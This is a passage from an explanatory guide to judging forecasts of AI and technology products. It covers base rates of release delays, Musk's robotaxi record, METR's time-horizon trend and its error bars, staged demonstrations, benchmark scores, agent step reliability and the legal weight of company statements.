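| Microsoft: Recall, a searchable record of what was on screen | May 2024, for 18 June | November 2024 to testers, April 2025 to customers | Five or ten months late |
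| Google: live camera in the Gemini app | May 2024, for 2024 | March 2025, to some users | Nearly three months late |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Haiku | June 2024, for 2024 | November 2024 | On time |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Opus | June 2024, for 2024 | None | Never released |
| Amazon: Alexa+ | February 2025, early access from March | End of March 2025 | On time, as a limited preview |
| xAI: Grok 3 | July 2024, for the end of 2024 | February 2025 | Seven weeks late |

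Six of the thirteen were on time, three more were less than three months late, and three never arrived. So 69% came within three months of the promised date, compared with 53% of the older software. This is weak evidence of improvement, because even if the thirteen were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 42% and 87%. The count also includes limited releases. Advanced Voice Mode, for example, is counted as one month late, but most paying ChatGPT users didn't get it until late September, about three months late.

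Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 but replaced it before release with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, about five months after the promised year ended. A question about the named product should resolve as "no", but someone who only cared about the ability would call it a delay. AI companies often replace a model before releasing it, so a judge should decide in advance whether a successor counts.

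Apple's more personal Siri is the best-known delay on the list. In June 2024 the company showed an assistant that could find facts in a user's messages and email and act inside apps. It advertised these abilities that autumn to sell its new iPhone. In March 2025 Apple admitted that the work was taking longer than expected, and it withdrew an advertisement. In June its software chief, Craig Federighi, said the first version had worked, but not reliably enough, so engineers had moved to a new design. Apple now planned to release it in 2026.

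Delays this long are fairly common. In the 1985–1995 count, 22% of products were still missing six months after their promised date. The delay was unusual for Apple, though, and critics treated it as an extraordinary failure. Apple delivered the easier parts of the same announcement on time, such as message summaries, which are useful even if they are sometimes clumsy. An assistant that sends the wrong message to the wrong person is worse than no assistant. The hardest feature in a bundle needs its own estimate, because a single promised date for the whole bundle is a poor guide to when that feature will arrive.

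### One speaker's own record

Elon Musk has made enough dated promises about self-driving cars that they could serve as their own reference class. The earlier promises in the table come from Verdict, a business technology site, and the later ones from Electrek's *Elon Musk's top 5 Tesla predictions for 2025 that didn't happen*. He made the January 2025 promise on the same results call as his Optimus forecast.

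| Date of promise | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One million robotaxis in operation | 2020 | Missed |
| 2022 | Mass production of a robotaxi | 2024 | A prototype in October 2024 |
| January 2025 | A paid service in Austin, Texas, without human supervision | June 2025 | About a dozen cars in June, with safety monitors on board |
| July 2025 | Service for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
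| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | About 30 |
| November 2025 | About 60 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | About 30 |

Both articles set out to list Musk's failures, so neither is a fair sample of his promises. Such lists can miss cases like the Austin launch, where the service opened in the month he had named, although Tesla kept an employee in each car. A fair success rate would count every dated promise of the same kind, kept or broken. According to Verdict, Musk said in 2018 that he has a problem with time but that his ideas "pretty much always happen". If he is right, his record is a reason to expect products late rather than never.

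Like any narrow class, a speaker's own record usually contains only a few cases, and these are often not independent. Musk's last three promises concern the same cars over the same six months, so it's fairer to count them as one. That leaves four promises, of which he kept one if the Austin launch counts despite its safety monitors, and none if it doesn't. His success rate is therefore 25% or 0%, but four cases are too few to justify giving his next deadline a 0% chance.

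A better method is to start from the broad class's base rate and adjust it for the speaker's own record. The judge treats the broad class as *k* extra cases in that record. If the base rate is *b* and the speaker has kept *s* promises out of *n*, the estimate is (*kb* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*). Wu and colleagues' 30% can serve as *b*, since it covers technology companies and counts only products that met their date. With *k* set at 4, the estimate for Musk is 15% if the Austin launch counts as a miss and about 28% if it counts as a success. With *k* at 10, which gives the broad class more weight, the estimates are 21% and 29%.

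Choosing *k* takes judgement. It should be small when the speaker's past promises closely resemble the new one, and large when they concern different products or a different company. For a speaker with no record, *n* is zero and the formula returns the base rate. Once a speaker has made thirty comparable promises, the base rate hardly affects the estimate.

How similar two promises are depends on the kind of target, such as a launch date or a volume, as well as on the product. Musk came close on the date of a small launch, but he missed every promise about numbers of cars or people served. Even in November, he predicted twice as many cars in Austin as Tesla had there at the end of the year. For a new promise from him about volume, such as several thousand robots within eleven months, the lower estimates are the more sensible starting point.

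## Extrapolating a measured trend and stating its error

When someone has measured an ability several times, a judge can extend the trend to the forecast's deadline to get a second estimate alongside the base rate.

### When a line is worth extending

Extrapolation requires a measure whose meaning hasn't changed, because a change in the test can look like progress. It also requires enough measurements to show how widely they scatter, since almost any line will fit fewer than about six. The forecaster should know what has driven the improvement, such as rising spending on computing power, and have a reason to expect that to continue until the deadline. The deadline should be close compared with the length of the record, since ten years of data support a forecast for next year much better than one for 2040.

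Many technologies improve by a fairly steady percentage each year, so the logarithm of the measured quantity plotted against time is a roughly straight line. In base 2, a rise of one unit is one doubling, so the doubling time is one divided by the slope. A slope of 1.7 units a year gives a doubling time of about seven months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

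The forecast then needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 80%. People often give the uncertainty of the slope instead, which is too narrow because even if the line is exactly right, the next measurement will land above or below it.

### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this error and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and applies the average change over the past *m* years. The average squared error *τ* years ahead is then proportional to

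*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, which adds the same error every year. The two terms are equal when *τ* equals *m*, so if a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, misjudging the rate adds more error than future shocks do. With five years of past changes, the typical error is 2.9 times as large five years ahead as one year ahead, and five times as large ten years ahead. With twenty years, those multiples fall to 2.4 and 3.8.

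To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the preceding few years of data. The errors grew the further ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Longer records gave smaller errors, up to 16 years of past changes, the most they could test on a good number of technologies. Beyond about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to check this.

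They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Their results therefore apply only to technologies that are already improving.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how wide a realistic error range can be. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after prices had fallen by an average of about 10% a year for 33 years. Extending that trend to 2030 gives about 15 cents. Their formula, adjusted for runs of good and bad years, gives a 95% range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar, and they put the chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013 at roughly 5%.

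Basing forecasts on the total number of units manufactured, a more plausible driver of progress than time, helps less than one might hope. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods. In the great majority of cases, their forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a certain kind of file from four names,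 take a person about a second. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

Skilled contractors attempted most of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then gave each AI model about eight tries at every task and fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

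The AI is usually several times faster than the person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work without help. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours, always solved roughly a third of such tasks, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

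Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As a check, the first and last models alone give 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 6.3 months.

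The pace in 2025 was faster. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. A threefold increase is log₂ 3, or 1.58, doublings, which over seven months gives a doubling time of about 4.4 months. But this estimate uses only two points, so a small change to either one changes it a lot. Counting from December 2024, when the 40-minute model, o1, came out, gives five months. Keeping the January start but using METR's August figure of 2 hours 17 minutes gives just under four.

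These differences matter more in longer forecasts. Over one year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a four-month one by 8. Over three years, the factors are 35 and 512. Errors in the starting level matter much less than errors in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1, using an earlier estimate of the trend, and calculated that models would reach tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while halving the speed of growth would delay it by 4.8 years.

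### What the time horizon leaves out

A horizon in hours does not translate directly to jobs, because the tasks used to measure it are much tidier than most work. A computer can score them automatically, and few of them penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or unclear criteria for success. The average task scored 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness, although AI improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

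The human times also come from people new to the project. On a few real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

Reliability is another problem, especially if agents need to work about 99% of the time, as Suleyman believes. If the fitted curve held that far out, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, on which the chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. That curve gives a little under two minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR has too few suitable tasks to estimate a 99% horizon. Even the 80% horizon is not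 fully independent of the 50% one, since the same two fitted numbers determine both, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the measure's limitations.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined the time-horizon scale itself in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and o1's was about 40 in late 2024, so some of the rapid growth between them probably reflects how little difficulty rises over that range, but this can't explain the growth since then.

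*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for recent models, and that AI companies train heavily on the same kinds of tasks. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a model's horizon considerably. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to measure general ability, but a weaker one to forecasts about software, since companies train on those tasks partly because customers want them done.

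METR's doubling time has held up better than its horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest contractors did the hardest tasks, a possible bias that the analysis did not test.

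### Early forecasts against later measurements

Suppose someone in January 2025 had known that o1's horizon was 39 minutes and had projected it forward at each of the two rates. The table compares those forecasts with what METR later measured, with 95% intervals in brackets. METR changed its task set in January 2026, so some models have two figures.

| Model | Forecast at 7 months | Forecast at 4 months | First version of the test | Second version |
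|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.1 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 7.4 hours | None | 12 hours (5–66) |

The slower forecast was too low every time, and on the second version of the test it fell below the whole interval. The error was larger than the uncertainty of the slope suggested. A doubling time between 166 and 240 days implies growth of 2.8 to 4.4 times between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the horizon grew more than sevenfold.

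Farmer and Lafond's work suggests a better interval. They found that the faster a technology improves, the less steadily it does so. If their relation also held for time horizons, a one-year forecast based on seven-month doubling would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. Applying it this way is speculative, since they studied costs and nothing in their data improved quite so fast. It would have given a central forecast of 3.3-fold growth in a year, with about a two-in-three chance of growth between 1.3-fold and 8-fold. Actual growth fell near the top of that range.

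Following the advice to use the longest record available would have produced a worse forecast here than using 2024 alone. But at the time there was little to support using the shorter record. Kwa and colleagues had fitted a trend to only the 2024 models, got a doubling time of about three months, and concluded that they could not extrapolate from it with any confidence. A forecaster in that position should publish the trend lines from both records.

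METR's "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" gave mid-2029 as its central estimate for when AI could complete month-long tasks, with an 80% interval about two years wide. METR warned that the interval left out most of the uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and from the gap between tests and real work. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon gives June 2027 with METR's newer doubling time of 131 days. The original doubling time of 207 days gives spring 2028, which is still earlier than the paper's estimate.

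The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, made more ambitious predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within about three years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on its published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Across all its numerical predictions, the group estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

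### What breaks a trend

The group did badly on SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks AI to fix real faults in software. It expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also guessed too high for that test. Scores like these have a ceiling, so they tend to follow an S-curve:

*S*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

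*L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date when the score *S* reaches half of it, and *k* sets the steepness. Early on, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. Later, equal progress produces ever smaller gains, for example from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 96% and then 119%. Plotting the logarithm of *S*/(*L* − *S*) is better because it turns the S-curve into a straight line. The forecaster still has to guess *L*, which can be below 100% if some questions are faulty.

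Time horizons can outgrow the tasks used to measure them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why the interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the apparent speed-up that winter might therefore have been a statistical artifact. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

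Replacing a test with a harder one makes it possible to measure stronger models, but it can also change the measured trend. METR's second version had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them were at least eight hours long, up from 14. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. METR (2026) reported that the new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations, and Lee's figure for GPT-5 the next month was 3 hours. The published horizons for GPT-5 have been 2.3, 3.6 and 3 hours.

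METR changed the test again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title ends with the phrase "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer ones and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, mainly where a computer can check the answer. But when AI models designed new tests for METR, its staff judged none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, and an extrapolation from the older tasks would have missed both weaknesses.

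Trends also break when their cause runs out. The computing power used to train the most impressive language models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues doubted it could rise by many more factors of ten within five years. They expected this to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, though better algorithms would make up part of the loss. Progress can also speed up, most obviously if AI starts doing a large share of AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025.

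### Are time horizons growing faster than exponentially?

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters instead expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before, which makes a large difference to long forecasts. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon grows 8-fold in one year, 64-fold in two, and about 1,000-fold in 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows about 10-fold in one year and 400-fold in two, and it becomes infinite after 40 months.

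An AI that could do at least half of the tasks human experts can do, however long the tasks are, would by definition have an infinite 50% horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such an AI, the curve must have bent upwards at some point. Kwa and colleagues accept this argument. However, the argument doesn't establish when the bend begins, and it depends on the assumption that such an AI will be built.

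Supporters also cite measurements from METR's second version of the test, which give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave the fast growth since 2024 as one reason for shortening their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Another argument is that AI will increasingly speed up its own development. Kwa and colleagues thought this speedup would probably become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, about where the best models were by 2026.

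One reason to favor a plain exponential is that it explained at least 96% of the variation in the original data with only two fitted numbers, while a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date fitted poorly. More flexible curves can always fit as well or better, but with only 12 models they are likely to be fitting noise. The faster growth since 2024 may have been a one-time jump. Around then, companies began training models through trial and error to carry out long sequences of actions. Kwa and colleagues thought the easy gains from this might run out, though they considered a lasting speed-up more likely.

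The data support a steeper line since about 2024, but they don't show that it is still getting steeper. A single change of slope is hard to distinguish from a smooth upward bend without several more years of measurements, and the ceiling made the most recent measurements the least precise. For forecasts one year ahead, the difference between 8-fold and 10-fold is smaller than the error in measuring a single model. Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on which assumption is used, so they should show the result under both.

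Lifland and his co-authors called this disagreement a huge weakness of time horizons, and by August 2026 they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In one of their examples, AI already doubles programmers' speed, the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and an AI company could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached 20-fold. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Forecasts based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but all three methods assume that recent growth continues. The three authors' own median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

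### Which 2025 forecasts had a trend behind them?

Musk had no usable data series for Optimus, because Tesla had not published a regular count of robots at work or of the tasks they completed. Suleyman had none for his memory forecast either, because tests of memory between sessions were too new to have a trend. The growth of context windows could have been plotted, but their size doesn't measure that kind of memory.

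The agent forecasts had only a weak trend to extrapolate. OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, dated from April 2024, so by January 2025 it had only a few scores, covering less than a year. The scores were percentages, which cannot rise above 100, and success on the test would not have shown whether agents had changed what companies produced. METR did not publish its estimates for computer use until July 2025, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* had to rely on less detailed data than the original software tests, but found exponential growth in other kinds of task too, at very different levels.

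Zuckerberg's prediction of an AI engineer came closest to having a proper series of measurements to extrapolate. METR published the time horizon only in March 2025, but most of the models in it already existed in January, so the January forecast of two to five hours by late 2025 was possible in principle. That forecast would have supported predicting a useful coding agent that year, but not one that could replace a mid-level engineer, whose projects last for weeks and depend on knowing the company's code.

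No comparable series existed for how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most for self-improvement. Even the starting value was uncertain. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions a year later, it had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025.

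## Weighing a demonstration, a test score and a company statement

After making an estimate from a base rate or a trend, a judge can adjust it using what the company has shown and said. How far each piece of evidence should move the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence is if the product is on schedule than if it is not.

### Updating a base rate

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

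new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the count of older software, 53% of products shipped within three months of the promised date, which gives odds of 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. Suppose that a month before the date, nobody outside the company has used the product. The judge guesses that this is true of 40% of products that will ship within the three months and 80% of those that won't. Multiplying the original odds by 40/80 gives new odds of 0.56, which is a probability of 0.56/1.56, or 36%.

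Such guesses are rarely based on data, so it helps to try a range. A ratio of 0.3 would give 25% and a ratio of 0.7 would give 44%. Remembering to make both guesses is harder. People who see an impressive video tend to ask only whether a company with a working product would release one. A company whose product is a year late would release one too, and may need the publicity more. If 90% of products that are on schedule and 80% of late ones have an impressive video, the ratio is 1.125 and the estimate rises from 53% to 56%. Reports from independent customers that the product works might be four times as likely if it is on schedule, which would raise the estimate from 53% to 82%.

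Multiplying the ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Ten articles about one video count as one piece of evidence. The announcement adds no evidence, because the base rate was calculated only from products that firms had announced.

### Demonstrations

Anyone judging a demonstration should ask whether the company edited the footage or rehearsed the task, whether a person was controlling the machine, and how many attempts failed.

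In December 2023 Google released a video in which Gemini, its new AI model, appeared to hold a spoken conversation about what a person was doing in front of a camera. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the model was responding to still frames from the footage and prompts typed by Google's staff, not to voice or video. The video's disclaimer, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, mentioned only shorter delays and shorter answers. Viewers had to find a separate blog post to learn about the still frames and typed prompts.

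Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and answers were genuine. The Decoder (2023), an AI news site, concluded that Gemini had the underlying abilities, although the spoken conversation had never happened. The video was therefore fair evidence that the model could interpret those pictures, but very poor evidence that customers would soon be able to talk to it about a live scene. Google began giving some Gemini app users a live camera feature in March 2025, fifteen months after the video.

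Optimus robots mingled with guests and served drinks at Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024. Bloomberg found that Tesla staff were controlling some of what the robots did from elsewhere, according to Xataka On. Remote control of a robot by a person is called teleoperation. An engineer told one guest that AI handled the walking, according to Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post by the sceptics' group The NESS, distinguishes teleoperation from autonomy and from pre-programmed movement, in which the robot repeats a fixed routine. According to the post, Tesla did not claim that the robots were autonomous, and the operators did not lie when guests asked them directly, but the operators worked out of sight.

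Two stock analysts disagreed about that evening. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley saw no "significant progress", while Dan Ives of Wedbush called the event "jaw-dropping", according to Entrepreneur's *'Not Yet Fully Autonomous'*. Jonas had the better argument about autonomy, which is what a factory robot needs. Still, the event did show that the robots could walk through a crowd, and that their arms and hands could serve a drink under a person's control. Teleoperation can also help train a robot, rather than just make up for an ability it lacks. Fortune (2025) notes that Tesla has trained its robots with workers wearing motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets.

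A year later Musk wrote that a clip of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated". If so, nobody was steering the robot, but viewers still didn't know how many takes Tesla had filmed. The number matters because, if a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing a good clip within 20 takes, and one that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to, so the better robot is only about 1.1 times as likely to produce one. In a single live attempt at a task chosen by an outsider, the better robot would be nine times as likely to succeed.

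### Test scores

A score depends on who ran the test, how many attempts the AI had and what they cost, and whether the developer had trained it on similar questions. On FrontierMath, for example, OpenAI reported a higher score for its own model than Epoch AI later measured. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, within the organisers' usual spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles. This was legitimate because the scored puzzles were different, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how o3 would handle unfamiliar problems.

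A score can also come from material unlike the customer's. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for the figure, according to Goodman and Metrey, two lawyers who reviewed the case. Workado said it had developed the detector on a wide range of writing, including blog posts, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained it only for academic text. An order that became final in August 2025 requires the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well such products work.

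Most published scores are average success rates for a single attempt, which are of limited use to someone who needs the work done every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and had each model try each task 20 times. A program checked the simulated company records for wrong, missing or extra changes.

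Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, on 57.4%, a gap of nine points. The gap was thirty points for tasks on which a model succeeded all 20 times, with Claude Opus 5 at 47.5% and Kimi-K3 at 17.6%. The choice of measure also makes a large difference for the small model Qwen3.8-27B, which succeeded on 52% of single attempts but succeeded every time on only 11% of tasks. It succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, so a company could film it completing almost nine in ten.

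Testing a product repeatedly on the same tasks can also make it look better than its average score suggests. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 3 tasks in 10,000. It did so on nearly half because it succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed often on others. The product might already be dependable for a firm whose work resembles the easier tasks. The test was easier than real work in one respect, since its simulated customers were cooperative and never changed their goals. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends also measuring whether an agent's methods and costs vary between attempts, because a firm has to budget for the work and audit it.

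### Many steps

An agent that does each step well can still be unreliable, because an error at any step can ruin the task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
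| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

An agent would need to get 99.95% of its steps right to complete 99% of 20-step tasks. A sceptic's forecast can be too low if it ignores the same arithmetic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once accuracy is high, small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.5%, a small change on a chart of scores, doubles the length of task that the agent can complete half the time.

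The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that earlier errors don't affect later steps, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that the agent detects a fraction *c* of its failures and retries each of those steps once, with the same chance of success. Its chance of completing a step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*. If *p* is 95%, an agent that detects every failure would complete 95% of 20-step tasks, and one that detects half of them would complete 59%, compared with 36% without retries.

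*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. In Li and colleagues' test, many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions, so neither the agent nor a customer would have seen an obvious sign of trouble. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by retrying, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

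Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task is still in dispute. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* treated the risk as constant, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably declines, which would make agents better at long tasks and worse at short ones than a constant rate implies.

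But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve of success against task length can't establish that the risk of failure per step declines as a task goes on, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 80% on the others, it fails at the first step 10.5% of the time on average. By the twentieth step, nearly all the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, and the failure rate across all remaining runs is about 1.3%. The measured risk has fallen by about seven-eighths, even though the risk per step within each task has stayed constant.

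Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two effects. Zhao's analysis of such runs suggests that the risk rose during tasks for the five leading models in the first version of METR's test. On the second version, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times, and both results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it scored the individual steps of long runs. Average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, treats independent steps as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, which seems right. The formula can help a judge see whether a claim is plausible, but measured success on whole tasks is better evidence when it has been published.

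### Company statements

Companies are more careful when a mistake would cost them something, so the place where a statement appears affects how much weight it deserves.

| Statement | Reason for care | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | The speaker's reputation, and sometimes securities law | Vague words, missing dates and inaccurate retellings |
| Product page with a date | Customers plan and pay on the strength of it | The company can change the page without notice |
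| Securities filing | Investors and regulators can act on false statements of fact | Forecasts get legal protection, and key terms may have no definition |
| Signed order | A customer has agreed to pay | The customer may be able to cancel, and an order shows demand, not that the product works |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide. A precise count of the machines running today, given in an interview, can be more useful evidence than a paragraph of hopes in a filing.

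US law gives forecasts much more protection than statements about the present. A safe harbor provision in the U.S. Code covers forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and product plans, by companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Investors who sue over such a statement lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. An executive speaking aloud can give a brief caution and refer listeners to a written list of risks, which is why results calls have a legal preamble.

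Because either condition is enough, many courts conclude that good warnings protect even a forecast that the speaker knew to be false. Critics object that a warning about what might happen isn't meaningful if the speaker is hiding a problem that already exists.

The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own case. It did not cover Altman's forecast about agents, because OpenAI was not a reporting company in January 2025. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, such as any forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. The provision creates no duty to update forecasts, so an old forecast that a company has never withdrawn is not evidence that the company still believes it.

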